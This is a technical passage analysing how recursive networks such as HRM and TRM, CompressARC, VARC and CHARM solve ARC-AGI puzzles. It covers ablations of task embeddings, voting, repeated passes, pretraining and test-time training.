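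ARC Prize's analysis of HRM describes the same behaviour both as "memorizing solutions" and as the work of "a kind of program synthesis substrate", meaning a medium in which training constructs programs. The first description fits what HRM does when it answers, and the second fits what happened during training. Someone who works out a rule, writes it on a card and reads it out a week later is also retrieving a stored program, but they still reasoned about the task when they worked out the rule.

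Critics can reply that finding a rule should not take so much training, since a person can see the rule from three examples. ARC Prize's run of HRM on 100 hidden tasks took 9 hours and 16 minutes, and CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. HRM also needs further training for each new task.

Cost per task does not show this difference well. HRM's run was the cheapest, at $1.48 per task, but it solved only 32% of the tasks. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task. OpenAI's o3, the first language model to score highly on ARC-AGI-1, cost about $26 per task in its cheaper configuration and $4,560 in its more expensive one. By February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring 93% at $1.88 per task.

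Chollet's formula does not support the critics' reply either, because further training on the same demonstrations adds no information. The reply depends on a later standard from ARC Prize, which since December 2024 has required developers to report efficiency, such as computing cost, alongside their scores. Vahdati and colleagues likewise treat cost as part of what the benchmark measures. By that standard, slow and repetitive training counts against a claim that HRM learns as efficiently as a person, but it does not show that HRM inferred no rules during training.

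It is more useful to compare how much learning a solver needs for its first task and for its thousandth. If it has a method that works across tasks, earlier learning should reduce what later tasks require. Zhao and colleagues' frozen network shows some reduction of this kind. A conventional table updated about 1,000 times as many numbers for each new puzzle, yet it solved only 19.7% of the 233 training puzzles, half as many as the frozen network with 512 numbers per puzzle. Retraining the whole network separately for every puzzle gave roughly the same accuracy as their method. The network had therefore already learned, from other tasks, most of what it needed for the puzzles it could solve. These results show a reduction in stored numbers, but training time would have to be measured separately. On harder puzzles, the version with 512 numbers per puzzle solved only 10.8% of 114 from the ARC-AGI-2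 public evaluation set.

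## Task identifiers and what removing them shows

The 512 numbers that Zhao and colleagues trained for each new puzzle served as a task embedding. HRM and TRM need such embeddings because they receive no demonstrations when they answer. Researchers have tested how much TRM depends on these embeddings by supplying wrong identifiers. They have also measured how much voting, repeated passes, network design and extra training data add to these models' scores.

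### From an input grid to an answer

Given the test input of the invented task, with its 7s and 3s, HRM or TRM would answer in five steps:

1. The software places the grid on a canvas of 30 by 30 cells, fills the unused cells with padding, and reads the canvas off as a sequence of 900 symbols.
2. It looks up the task identifier in a table and finds the matching embedding, a list of 512 numbers, which it puts at the front of the sequence.
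3. The network processes the sequence over and over, revising a draft answer as it goes.
4. An output layer turns the last draft into one symbol per cell, and the software crops the padding to recover a grid.
5. The software repeats all this for up to 1,000 rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the input, each with its own identifier. It reverses the changes and submits the most common answer, or the two most common if the rules allow two attempts.

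HRM carries out the third step with two networks of four layers each. Each network keeps a *state*, a set of numbers that holds its work so far. The low-level network updates its state twice, using the input and the high-level state, and then the high-level network updates its state once from the result. Two rounds of this make one outer pass, after which the output layer can read a draft from the high-level state. The model makes up to 16 outer passes, each starting from the states the previous one left.

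Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this design to create TRM. A single network of two layers does both jobs, and the two states have plainer meanings: *y* is the current answer and *z* is working memory. With *x* standing for the input grid and its task embedding, the central loop is:

```
z ← net(x, y, z)     six times: revise the working memory
y ← net(y, z)        once: revise the answer
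```

One outer pass runs this loop three times, applying the network 21 times. Sixteen passes apply it 336 times, so a model with 7 million parameters can do a lot of computation on one grid.

For both models, training compares the draft with the correct output after every outer pass and adjusts the weights each time, a method called *deep supervision*. It also adjusts the embedding of the task the example came from. In TRM, the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, is 100 times higher for the embeddings than for the network.

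A demonstration pair can influence a later answer only through the changes it made to the shared network and to its task's embedding. Because every task uses the same network, only the embedding can determine which learned rules the network applies.

### Supplying the wrong identifier

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested TRM with two kinds of wrong identifier, keeping the test inputs, weights and 1,000-vote procedure the same. In one test, every task received the same "blank" identifier, whose embedding had gone through training but belonged to no evaluation task. In the other, each task received a random wrong identifier. TRM's score fell from 40% to zero in both tests.

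The architecture makes some such collapse almost inevitable. TRM's answer depends on two things:

```
answer = f(input grid, task embedding)
```

The function *f* is the same for all tasks, so if they also share the same embedding, the model applies one fixed transformation to 400 tasks with different rules. Nothing in a grid of 7s and 3s indicates whether to recolour, mirror or crop it, so a person given only that grid would do no better.

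The architecture does not quite guarantee a score of zero, however. A task's input grids often look alike, and the shared network trained on the demonstration inputs, so it could have learned to recognise a task from its grids and recall the rule without the identifier. TRM evidently did not learn this, probably because every training example included the correct identifier.

A different training method can produce the opposite result. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) studied Vision ARC (VARC), the image-processing network that Hu introduced. VARC also has an embedding of 512 numbers for each task, but it normally retrains the whole network on each test task's demonstrations before answering. Fixing the embedding at random values or at zero reduced accuracy very little, because the retrained network could store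 the rule in its own weights without using the embedding.

The two experiments show where TRM and VARC each store what they have learned about a task, but not whether that is a memorised answer or a rule that would work on new grids. We therefore can't conclude from them that TRM memorises and VARC does not. Wrong identifiers would reduce TRM's score to zero whether its embeddings led only to stored output grids or to perfectly general rules.

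TRM and HRM were both trained without the test outputs, which is evidence against their having memorised the answers. But most tasks have a single test input that resembles the demonstrations, so a rule could fit the demonstrations and the test input and still fail on another input for the same task.

### Swapping identifiers between tasks

A sharper test would give the model one task's input with another task's identifier, and check whether it applies the other task's rule. Suppose that a second task mirrors its grids from left to right. For the input of the invented task, the two rules give different outputs:

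```
Test input      Majority rule      Mirror rule
0 7 0           0 7 0              0 7 0
3 7 7           7 7 7              7 7 3
3 0 0           7 0 0              0 0 3
```

Given the mirror task's identifier, a model that had learned a general mirror rule would return the grid on the right. A model that had only stored answers might return one of the task's output grids. A jumble of cells would suggest that the model's rule works only on grids like those in the task's demonstrations.

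The random-identifier experiment came close to this, but Roye-Azar and colleagues marked every answer against the original task's solution, so they would have counted a perfectly mirrored grid as a failure, the same as a jumbled one. If they kept the outputs, the result might already be in them.

Nobody appears to have published a proper swap test for HRM or TRM. It would need a program for each rule, to compute the correct answer on another task's grid, and pairs of tasks whose rules make sense on each other's inputs. "Extend the red line", for example, means nothing on a grid without red. Such programs are available for many tasks. Michael Hodel's Re-ARC can generate and check new examples for the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to write similar programs for all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks. Researchers could also use these programs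 for an easier test: keep the correct identifier and supply hundreds of new inputs to see how widely the learned rule applies.

In the closest experiment so far, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) swapped HRM's internal states instead of its identifiers. When the high-level state from one Sudoku puzzle was inserted while the model was solving another, the output shifted towards the first puzzle, and the model overwrote some of the second puzzle's given digits. In mazes the low-level state mattered more, and replacing it from the fourth pass onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points.

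These swaps show that the states carry information about a particular puzzle and that the model uses it. But every Sudoku has the same rules, so the swaps transferred a partly finished solution, whereas swapping identifiers on ARC would transfer a rule. The researchers did not try state swaps on ARC because its tasks differ so much that the results would be hard to interpret.

### Reading the embeddings

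Researchers can also look for the rule in the embedding itself with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the type of rule, from a network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on tasks it was not trained on, the numbers contain that property in an easily readable form.

Deliège and colleagues ran such probes on VARC. They built an artificial dataset with 15 rules for moving or enlarging a single coloured cell, and fitted a probe to one training task per rule. The probe then identified the correct rule for all 150 new tasks from their embeddings, where chance accuracy was 6.7%. On ConceptARC, which sorts its tasks into 16 concepts, a probe identified the correct concept for 60.6% of tasks, compared with 6.2% by chance.

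These embeddings came from freezing the network and training only the embedding on each new task. Under VARC's usual method, which trains both together on the new task, the probes scored 11.3% and 21.3%. Two models' embeddings can therefore have the same size and position in the network but contain very different information.

The embeddings also revealed overlap between the public training and evaluation sets. When the researchers matched each evaluation task to its closest training task, the closest pair was one they describe as exact duplicates under different identifiers. HRM and TRM trained on both sets, so their training data included the same rule under two identifiers.

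No comparable probe of HRM's or TRM's embeddings seems to exist. The VARC results make it more plausible that such embeddings represent rules, because the probe for the artificial rules was trained on embeddings that VARC had learned jointly across many tasks, as HRM and TRM learn theirs. But VARC is a different network, and a successful probe would not settle the question by itself.

Rodrigues and Kang show why. They fitted probes to HRM's internal states on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2, and could read many properties of the puzzles and solutions with about 90% accuracy. They then removed from the states the directions that the probes had relied on. This harmed the model's answers about as much as removing random directions did. The information was present, but the model did not seem to depend on it in the form that the probe had found. (Their ARC model was a public checkpoint that they had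 trained further on a smaller selection of puzzles.)

A stronger experiment would edit an embedding and predict how the output should change. Deliège and colleagues tried this with a version of VARC that had learned to move a cell one step or three steps to the right. They could not find an embedding that moved it four steps, either by combining the known embeddings or by automated search. They suspect the cause is the network, which had never been trained to add moves together. If so, an embedding can specify only what the network has already learned to perform.

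### Replacing identifiers with demonstrations

The most direct control would replace the identifiers with the demonstrations and keep the network, the training tasks and the voting the same. That model could attempt tasks absent from its training data, and researchers could test it with altered demonstrations.

HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried a version of this. They said that demonstrations in context had worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that embeddings performed significantly better on ARC itself, which has few examples. They also described the change as a complex engineering problem. ARC Prize reports no figures from the comparison, did not repeat it, and lists the question as still open.

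Their explanation is plausible. With identifiers, each demonstration pair trains the model directly on one task's rule. A model that reads demonstrations must learn to infer rules from examples, which is harder, and each of HRM's 960 tasks gives it only one rule to practise on. The input would also be much longer, since three demonstrations and a test input make seven grids, or 6,300 symbols instead of 900.

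If the developers are right, their choice of embeddings raised HRM's score but made it harder to interpret. A model that reads demonstrations might have solved fewer tasks, but each success would have been clearer evidence that it could infer a rule at test time.

### How much comes from voting and augmentation

The identifier is necessary for TRM's score, but it does not account for the whole of it. Researchers have changed other parts of these systems one at a time, with the following results on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set:

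| Change | System tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 votes instead of a single run | TRM, public checkpoint | 29.25% | 40.00% |
| Four latent cycles instead of one, both with voting | TRM, public checkpoint | 38.25% | 40.50% |
| Training with repeated outer passes instead of one | HRM | 19% | 39% |
| HRM's two networks instead of a plain transformer | HRM's training method | 35.7% | 39.0% |
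| Adding generated examples of the public training tasks | Zhao and colleagues' network, with a full embedding table | 60.0% | 78.5% |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the TRM tests count one answer per task and Zhao and colleagues count two. The TRM figures come from Roye-Azar and colleagues, and the HRM figures come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of ARC Prize's experiments.

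Voting helps because a model's mistakes tend to differ from one another. If TRM gets 300 of the 1,000 versions right and makes many different errors on the other 700, the correct grid still gets the most votes. Each version also has its own embedding, so the vote can cancel out errors in individual embeddings. This is legitimate, since it uses no information about the hidden answer. But the 40% is the combined result of 1,000 runs, and a single run on the original grid scored only 29%.

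The vote also misses many correct answers. In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained TRM and HRM from their published code. Their TRM scored 40.0% with one answer per task, but the correct grid was among 1,000 answers for 64.4% of tasks. For HRM, the figures were 34.4% and 60.5%. Both models produced the right grid at least once for about a quarter of the tasks without ranking it first.

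ARC Prize found that augmentation mattered more in HRM's training than in its voting. With 300 versions of each task, HRM scored nearly as well as with the original 1,000, and with only 30 it came within 4% of the best result. HRM can answer only versions it has trained on, so the model with 30 versions also had at most 30 votes. When ARC Prize reduced only the number of votes, the scores of models trained on many versions fell relatively little.

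That finding is hard to reconcile with TRM's loss of almost 11 points without voting. The models and tests differed, so it is unclear whether TRM relies more on voting than HRM does or whether HRM would also have dropped sharply with a single vote.

### Repeated passes

Both models have a reputation for reasoning largely because they make repeated passes, which can look like a person checking and correcting an answer. Two experiments show why HRM's passes matter more in training than when it answers.

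ARC Prize trained versions of HRM with different numbers of outer passes. Going from one to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering still beat a model trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. Training the model to refine its answers had evidently made its first answer much better.

The public TRM checkpoint also reaches nearly all of its final score early. It gained two points after the first latent cycle, almost all of them in the second, and the score did not change when Roye-Azar and colleagues continued to six cycles. These cycles are the inner updates of TRM's working memory, not the outer passes that ARC Prize counted. This checkpoint was trained with four cycles, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau's strongest model used six, and a model trained with more cycles might benefit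 more from the later ones.

Wang and colleagues, who developed HRM, had also reported that extra computation at test time helped considerably on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC. They suggested that ARC solutions usually need only a few transformations. Their pictures of HRM's drafts fit this explanation. The model appeared to try possibilities and backtrack on Sudoku, while on ARC it improved the grid steadily in small steps.

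### The design of the network

The HRM paper credited the model's success to its two-level design. In its main comparison, a transformer of the same size (the standard type of network in language models) scored 21%, about half of HRM's 40.3%, with what Wang and colleagues describe as the same training setup. This seemed to support the paper's explanation, but HRM also differed from the transformer in its repeated passes.

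ARC Prize separated the two by running a transformer with 27 million parameters through HRM's full procedure, including the outer passes. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM, and the models scored about the same with a single outer pass. Some of the gap may reflect HRM's extra computation. The 21% baseline is also close to the 19% that HRM scored when trained with one pass, which suggests that the missing passes explain most of the difference between the baseline and the full HRM.

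Later studies disagree about how well a network can do without repeating layers. Gao and colleagues compared two transformers that used the same amount of computation. One had 32 separate layers and scored 23.75%, while the other applied four layers eight times and scored 40.0%. Their ordinary eight-layer transformer of standard width scored 8.5%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also trained an eight-layer transformer without repetition, which scored 30.75%, close to the 32.0% of their retrained HRM but well below TRM's 40.0%. All these scores allow one answer per task. The 22-point gap between the two eight-layer transformers suggests that the measured benefit of repetition depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the network without it.

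Some less prominent design choices matter as much as repetition. When Gao and colleagues replaced one activation function, a formula that lets a layer do more than add and scale its inputs, their own model's score fell from 45% to 30%. In a smaller version that repeated its layers eight times, they varied how many of the repetitions the training procedure learned from. The model scored 36.25% when training used all eight, 39.5% when it used the last five, and 22.5% when it used only the last one.

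Training data had an even larger effect. Zhao and colleagues raised their score by more than 18 points by adding generated examples, none of which came from an evaluation task. ARC Prize had concluded from its HRM experiments that learning from other tasks brought limited benefit. The later result shows that a similar kind of network can benefit much more when it is trained on many more examples from other tasks.

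### Limits of recursion

In 2026, several teams investigated why repeating a network does not keep improving its answers. Shakhvalieva and colleagues gave their model more outer passes at test time than it had used in training. Accuracy rose most on arithmetic and Sudoku, but gains on ARC were limited. Making the repeated block deeper or wider did not consistently help. They also found that, with the number of parameters held equal, one shared network did better on ARC-AGI-1 than separate high-level and low-level networks.

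Rodrigues and Kang reached a similar view from Sudoku, where good results required repetition but not HRM's division into two levels. Networks that repeatedly revised the whole grid improved over 16 steps, while an ordinary transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells per puzzle. A simple repeated transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) offers a reason HRM sometimes stops improving. HRM's internal state can reach a *fixed point*, where another pass doesn't change it. Some fixed points correspond to correct solutions and others to false ones. HRM tends to stay at the first one it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting state, and the paper calls this guessing. If that solution is false, more passes won't correct it.

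This might also help explain the benefit of voting. Rotating or recolouring a grid gives the model a different input and embedding, so it may avoid a false solution where it got stuck before. Extra passes on the original grid don't help in this way. That would fit the results for the public TRM checkpoint, which gained almost 11 points from voting and about two from further cycles, but nobody seems to have tested the explanation on ARC.

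## Rules learned from one task's examples at test time

Voting and repeated passes affect how well a network uses what it has learned, but they don't show whether that knowledge came from the task's own demonstrations or from other tasks. Researchers can test the two sources separately, although the results are easy to misread.

### A two-by-two comparison

The cleanest design puts one network through four conditions. The researcher either trains it on other tasks beforehand (*pretraining*) or does not, and either trains it on the target task's demonstrations or does not. For TRM on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, the results are approximately:

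| | No training on the target's demonstrations | Training on the target's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No training on other tasks | 0% (untrained network) | 19.6% |
| Training on other tasks | About 0% (estimate) | 37.5% |

The right-hand column comes from Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). They pretrained one copy of TRM on the 1,302 demonstration pairs of the public training tasks and left another copy with random weights. Each copy then trained on a single evaluation task, answered it, and was reset to its starting weights before the next one, so that no evaluation task could help with another. They call this protocol "inductive", in a sense unrelated to writing programs.

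The estimate in the lower left comes from CHARM, a related network that Zhao and colleagues built. Before training on a new puzzle's demonstrations, no version of CHARM or its conventional counterpart solved more than 1.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles they tried, and none solved any from the public evaluation set. With an untrained task embedding, the network has to guess the rule from the test input.

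That cell need not be empty for a model that reads demonstrations in context. Akyürek and colleagues tested a language model that solved 5% of its tasks this way before any test-time training.

ARC Prize's experiment with HRM does not fit neatly into this table. Leaving out 560 of the 960 training tasks lowered the score from 41% to 31%, but HRM still trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together. ARC Prize noted this and proposed a stronger version that would run the whole procedure separately on each evaluation task. The team did not have time to do this, but they guessed that HRM would score about 21%, the figure they gave for CompressARC.

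Nobody appears to have published that run for HRM itself. The 19.6% above comes from essentially the same experiment on HRM's successor, and it is close to the guess. mvakde's transformer also scored 20% when trained on each task separately. If HRM behaves like these two, other tasks supply about half of its score, with ten points coming from the 560 tasks that ARC Prize removed and roughly another ten from the 399 it kept.

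### Why the two contributions do not add up

Training on the target task's demonstrations raises an untrained TRM from zero to 19.6%, while training only on other tasks leaves it at about zero. If the two contributions were additive, a network with both would score about 20%, but TRM scored 37.5%. The other 18 points depend on having both sources together. Training on other tasks doesn't help until the network also has information about what the new task requires, and the demonstrations raise the score more when the network can already process grids.

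For this reason, the share of a score that "comes from" the target's demonstrations depends on what the researcher removes first. Removing the 560 extra tasks from HRM's training lowers its score by a quarter, which suggests that the evaluation tasks supply the other three quarters. Removing the evaluation tasks instead would lower the score to about zero, which suggests that they supply all of it. Both calculations are correct, so reporting all four cells is more informative than giving a single percentage.

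The cells also depend on how long the network trains. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measure the amount of training in one stage by the number of examples that the network processes:

```
B = D × V × P
```

- **B** is the total number of examples presented to the network.
- **D** is the number of original demonstration pairs.
- **V** is the number of versions of each task, including the original.
- **P** is the average number of times that each version of a pair appears.

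For a task with three demonstrations, VARC's usual settings give 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300 examples, and TRM's give 3 × 1,001 × 100 = 300,300. The researchers trained both networks with both amounts, and the larger amount gave a higher score in every comparison. The difference was greatest without pretraining. With 1,001 versions of each task, TRM scored about 2% after the shorter training and 19.6% after the longer, so the shorter training alone would have wrongly suggested that TRM learns almost nothing from a single task.

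TRM's longer training took about 150 hours for all 400 tasks on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 10 to 14 hours for the shorter training. Each score comes from one run, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

Pretraining on other tasks raised VARC's score from 35.5% to 40.0%, a gain of 4.5 points, whereas other tasks added 18 points to TRM's best score. VARC is larger, with 18 million parameters to TRM's 7 million, and has more built-in assumptions. It treats each grid as a two-dimensional image and trains on shifted and enlarged copies. TRM may have to learn from other tasks some of what VARC's designers built in, though the study did not test this.

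Other tasks also contribute more when they supply more data. Hu pretrained the same 18-million-parameter version of VARC on about 400,000 pairs, most generated from the rules of the public training tasks, and it scored 54.5%. The 60.4% mentioned earlier came from combining several models. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out the generated pairs so that both networks would have the same data. With those pairs, the gap between pretrained and untrained VARC would be closer to 19 points than to five.

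### CompressARC: finding the shortest description of a puzzle

CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), was never pretrained, whereas most systems in the upper-right cell are there because a researcher removed their pretraining. It gives each puzzle its own 76,000-parameter network, which starts from random weights and trains for 2,000 steps on that puzzle alone. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks, with two answers allowed per task.

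The method follows the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. In the invented task, a cell with ten possible values takes about 3.3 bits, so a grid of nine cells takes about 30 bits and the five known grids take about 150. A program that contains the majority rule has to store only the three inputs, at 90 bits, because it can calculate the two demonstration outputs. If the rule takes fewer than 60 bits, this description is shorter than a plain list of the grids. The program also produces a grid for the missing test output, and the method assumes that the shortest description will produce the right one.

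Nobody can search through all possible programs. Liao and Gu therefore fix the outline of the program and search only for the numbers that go into it:

1. The program draws an array of random numbers, *z*, from a distribution that training adjusts to suit the puzzle.
2. A neural network turns *z* into a probability for every colour in every cell. It does this for all the grids, inputs as well as outputs, including the missing one.
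3. The program stores whatever corrections it needs to reproduce the known grids exactly.

Training makes the program shorter by reducing its approximate length:

```
L = KL( N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I) ) + cross-entropy( predicted grids, known grids )
```

N(0, I) is random noise with no information about the puzzle, and N(μ, Σ) is the distribution learned for *z* during training. The KL divergence between them measures how much information about this puzzle the program has to store in *z*. The cross-entropy measures the length of the corrections, and it is large when the network gives the known grids a low probability. Neither term includes the missing output.

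A network could reduce the second term by storing every grid in *z*, but that would increase the first. If it left *z* empty, the corrections would be long. A rule that holds for all the pairs reduces the total because the network can store it once and use it for every pair. In practice, Liao and Gu gave extra weight to reproducing the known grids, which they found worked better than weighting the terms equally.

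In one public training puzzle, the solver has to colour a set of boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training on this puzzle, 14 of the 18 parts of *z* held no information. The other four held the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table that matched each direction to a colour, which is close to how a person would describe the rule. The result was partly luck, since in some repeat runs one of these four parts also ended up empty, and the network usually failed in those runs.

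### What the network's design contributes

CompressARC starts afresh on every puzzle, so it cannot memorise other tasks. However, its designers, Liao and Gu, used the public training puzzles to decide what to build into the network, and they describe its architecture as heavily engineered.

The network treats a puzzle the same way if someone rotates it, reflects it, swaps its colours or changes the order of its examples. It has to use part of its description to specify any departure from these symmetries, such as a rule that applies only to red cells. Special layers shift a grid by one cell or carry a value across it in a straight line. The software also assumes that a colour missing from the puzzle will be missing from the answer. When all the demonstration outputs are the same size as their inputs, it assumes that the test output will be too.

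Liao and Gu believe that individual layers give the network specific abilities. It can crop a grid, fill gaps in a pattern and join dots with lines, but it cannot count, reflect a shape, repeat an operation many times or tell whether cells are connected. It would therefore probably fail both the invented task and the mirror task. The network treats a puzzle and its mirror image alike, but this does not enable it to reflect a shape.

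The network's design also determines which rules count as short. The rule "4 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 5" fits both demonstrations of the invented task, and naming its four colours takes only about 13 bits. This may be the shortest rule available to a network that cannot count, but it would wrongly leave the 7s and 3s in the test input unchanged. A preference for short descriptions favours the intended rule only if the network can express that rule in few bits.

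Liao and Gu compared CompressARC with a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, also trained from scratch on one puzzle at a time. The U-Net solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks, which shows that training on a single task is not enough without a suitable method. But the U-Net did not minimise description length, lacked CompressARC's built-in symmetries, and automatically scored zero whenever a puzzle's outputs differed in size from its inputs. Because of these combined differences, the comparison doesn't show how much of CompressARC's 20% comes from compression and how much from the architecture.

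The compression explanation is less certain because the formula for *L* leaves out the network's weights, which are also part of the program. A typical puzzle has about 2,300 bits of known grids, and even at one bit per weight, 76,000 weights could hold more than 30 times that amount. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and think that including the weights might improve the results. In another of their puzzles, part of *z* lost most of its information during training while the answer stayed the same. They believe the information had moved into the weights, which *L* does not count.

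The same weights process every example and every colour, which limits what they can store. This limit may be why the method works as well as it does despite the omission, in which case the architecture matters even more.

CompressARC also solved 34.75% of the public training puzzles, compared with 20% of the evaluation puzzles. The training puzzles are easier, but its designers also used them. Chollet distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developers. Every puzzle was new to the network, but only the evaluation puzzles were meant to be new to its developers.

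With other networks for comparison, the importance of design becomes clearer. All these scores are for ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks, with two answers allowed:

| Network | Trained on the target task alone | Also trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.75% | Not tested |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| mvakde's transformer | 20% | 44% |
| CompressARC | 20% | Not tested |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |

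VARC scored well above 20%, so the three scores near that level do not mark a limit on what a network can learn from one task. The entries in the right-hand column are not fully comparable, because mvakde's transformer also trained on the other evaluation tasks, while TRM and VARC did not.

mvakde tested the transformer in other ways as well. Its score fell to 24% without the task embeddings. It also fell to 24% when mvakde replaced the encoding that tells the network where each cell is in its grid, and whether the grid is an input or an output, with one that records only the cell's place in a sequence. The position encoding contains nothing about any particular task, yet losing it cost 20 points, almost as much as losing every other task.

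This model scored 24% without task embeddings, which is surprising because, like TRM, it receives only the test input when it answers. It may have learned to recognise some tasks from their grids, unlike TRM, which scored zero with the wrong identifiers.

### Test-time training on top of pretraining

The best-known results from test-time training are in the lower-right cell because they come from language models with extensive pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues' largest model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 53.0% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. Combining the model with a system that writes programs raised this to 61.9%. Akyürek and colleagues report that test-time training made their models up to six times as accurate as the same models with only ordinary fine-tuning. ARC Prize reported in its review of 2024 that the method scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

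That comparison is in the bottom row of the table. It shows that training on a task's demonstrations helps a pretrained language model a great deal, but not how much of the model's performance comes from pretraining on text from across the internet, possibly including ARC tasks. Training the same architecture from random weights on three demonstrations would fill the top row, but a network of 8 billion parameters would be a poor choice for that.

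ARC Prize (2025) credits test-time training, together with augmentation, for the top scores of two yearly competition winners, the ARChitects in 2024 and NVARC in 2025. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) argues for the same approach, in which the network learns new abstractions while taking the test. Cole's team, MindsAI, came third in 2025 with 12.64%.

NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, at about 20 cents per task. It combined an improved version of the ARChitects' model with components based on TRM, and it relied heavily on synthetic puzzles for pretraining. The NVIDIA team that built it names synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering as its three main ideas. The final score reflects all three together. Without results for versions that lack either the synthetic data or the test-time training, we can't tell whether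 the system learned most of its rules from the synthetic puzzles or from each task's demonstrations.

A much smaller model gives a rough idea of the effect of test-time training. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, released by the developer N8python, includes transformers for ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million to 440 million parameters. With one answer and no test-time training, the 50-million-parameter version solved 0.75% of the public evaluation tasks after pretraining on 100 million tokens and 9.0% after 3 billion. With test-time training, the longer-trained version reached 47.75%. That result also benefited from 128 augmented versions of each test input and a second answer, so only part of the 39-point increase is due to training on the demonstrations.

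McGovern's experiments with TRM separate training on public tasks from training at test time. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, the model first trained on 1,280 public tasks for 48 hours on four data-centre processors. The training data included the demonstrations from the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks, and the model then scored 10% on those tasks. McGovern submitted the model to the 2025 competition, where it trained on the hidden tasks' demonstrations for 12,500 steps and scored 6.67%.

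According to McGovern, a model trained from scratch within the competition's time limit would have scored close to zero. Pretraining therefore helped TRM adapt to tasks that it had never trained on. How much it helped is hard to measure, because TRM's score of 6.67% represents only eight of 120 tasks, and resubmitting the same pretrained model with small changes sometimes gave half that score. Another model, pretrained on more data, scored 4.25%, and one pretrained only on hard tasks scored 1.27%. The 1.27% score is low enough to suggest that TRM benefits from training on varied tasks, including easy ones.

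McGovern suggests that much of what passes from one task to another concerns grid sizes and colours rather than the transformations themselves. In a further comparison, the model seemed able to reach similar accuracy whether it trained on one, eight or 120 tasks at a time, but joint training needed less computing. This appears to contradict the large drops that both mvakde and Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck found. However, McGovern gives no scores for the comparison, and it used ARC-AGI-2, where the model solved so few tasks that a real difference would be hard to see.

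### Freezing the shared network

Retraining all of a pretrained network's weights on a new task can draw on rules the network already had or build new ones. Freezing the shared weights and training only a new task embedding prevents new rules from being built. If the network then solves the task, it must already have been able to carry out the transformation, and training only had to find an embedding that produces it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the necessary operation or training may have missed an embedding that would have worked.

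McGovern took a version of TRM pretrained on ARC-AGI-1 and trained only new embeddings for the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks. The score stayed near zero. Training the whole network worked much better, as did training the embeddings first and then the whole network. Six of the tasks were also in the pretraining data, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the scores. McGovern concluded that adapting TRM required changing its shared weights.

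CHARM, which Zhao and colleagues released in September 2026, produced the opposite result. With the model's ARC-AGI-1 weights frozen, training the 512 numbers specific to each new puzzle for 1,000 steps raised the score on the 233 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles from 0.9% to 39.7%.

The difference probably lies in how the two systems store a task. McGovern found that TRM's separate embeddings for versions of the same task were about as far apart as those for different tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 steps supplied 128,000 examples, spread over nearly 1,000 versions. If each version had its own embedding, each embedding would be trained on only about 130 examples. CHARM uses the same 512 numbers for all versions of a task, so those numbers are trained on all 128,000 examples.

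Zhao and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their frozen network solved only 4.5% of 114 public evaluation puzzles with a separate embedding for each version, and almost none when those embeddings were narrower. It solved 10.8% with one shared embedding. Adding a single shared vector to the conventional table also improved performance substantially. McGovern's result is therefore weak evidence that TRM's shared weights lacked the necessary operations, because the weights may have contained them without an efficient way to select them. CHARM's starting networks were also strong, solving about 78% of a sample of 60 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so they may have had more operations to select from.

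Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe a similar pattern in earlier work on VARC. Training only the task embedding solved a significant fraction of the tasks, and training the rest of the network afterwards improved the results moderately.

For CHARM, one can estimate what frozen weights leave out by comparing them with full retraining:

| What trains on each new puzzle | 233 training puzzles | 114 public evaluation puzzles |
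|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% | 0% |
| 512 numbers | 39.7% | 10.8% |
| 512 shared numbers plus 32 for each version | 43.6% | 12.2% |
| The whole 512-number network, separately for each puzzle | 47.0% | 14.0% |

With the 512 numbers, the network scores more than three quarters as high as it does with full retraining on both sets. The second set is much harder, and even full retraining solves only 14% of it. The network's existing operations are enough for many of the easier puzzles but few of the harder ones, and changing all the weights for 1,000 steps adds little.

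CHARM freezes the weights that combine its stored numbers, and each puzzle changes only its own numbers, so the model could learn the puzzles one after another and keep its original accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. When Zhao and colleagues let those weights change as well, with no safeguard, accuracy on the new puzzles fell from about 41% just after learning them to 6% at the end of the sequence.

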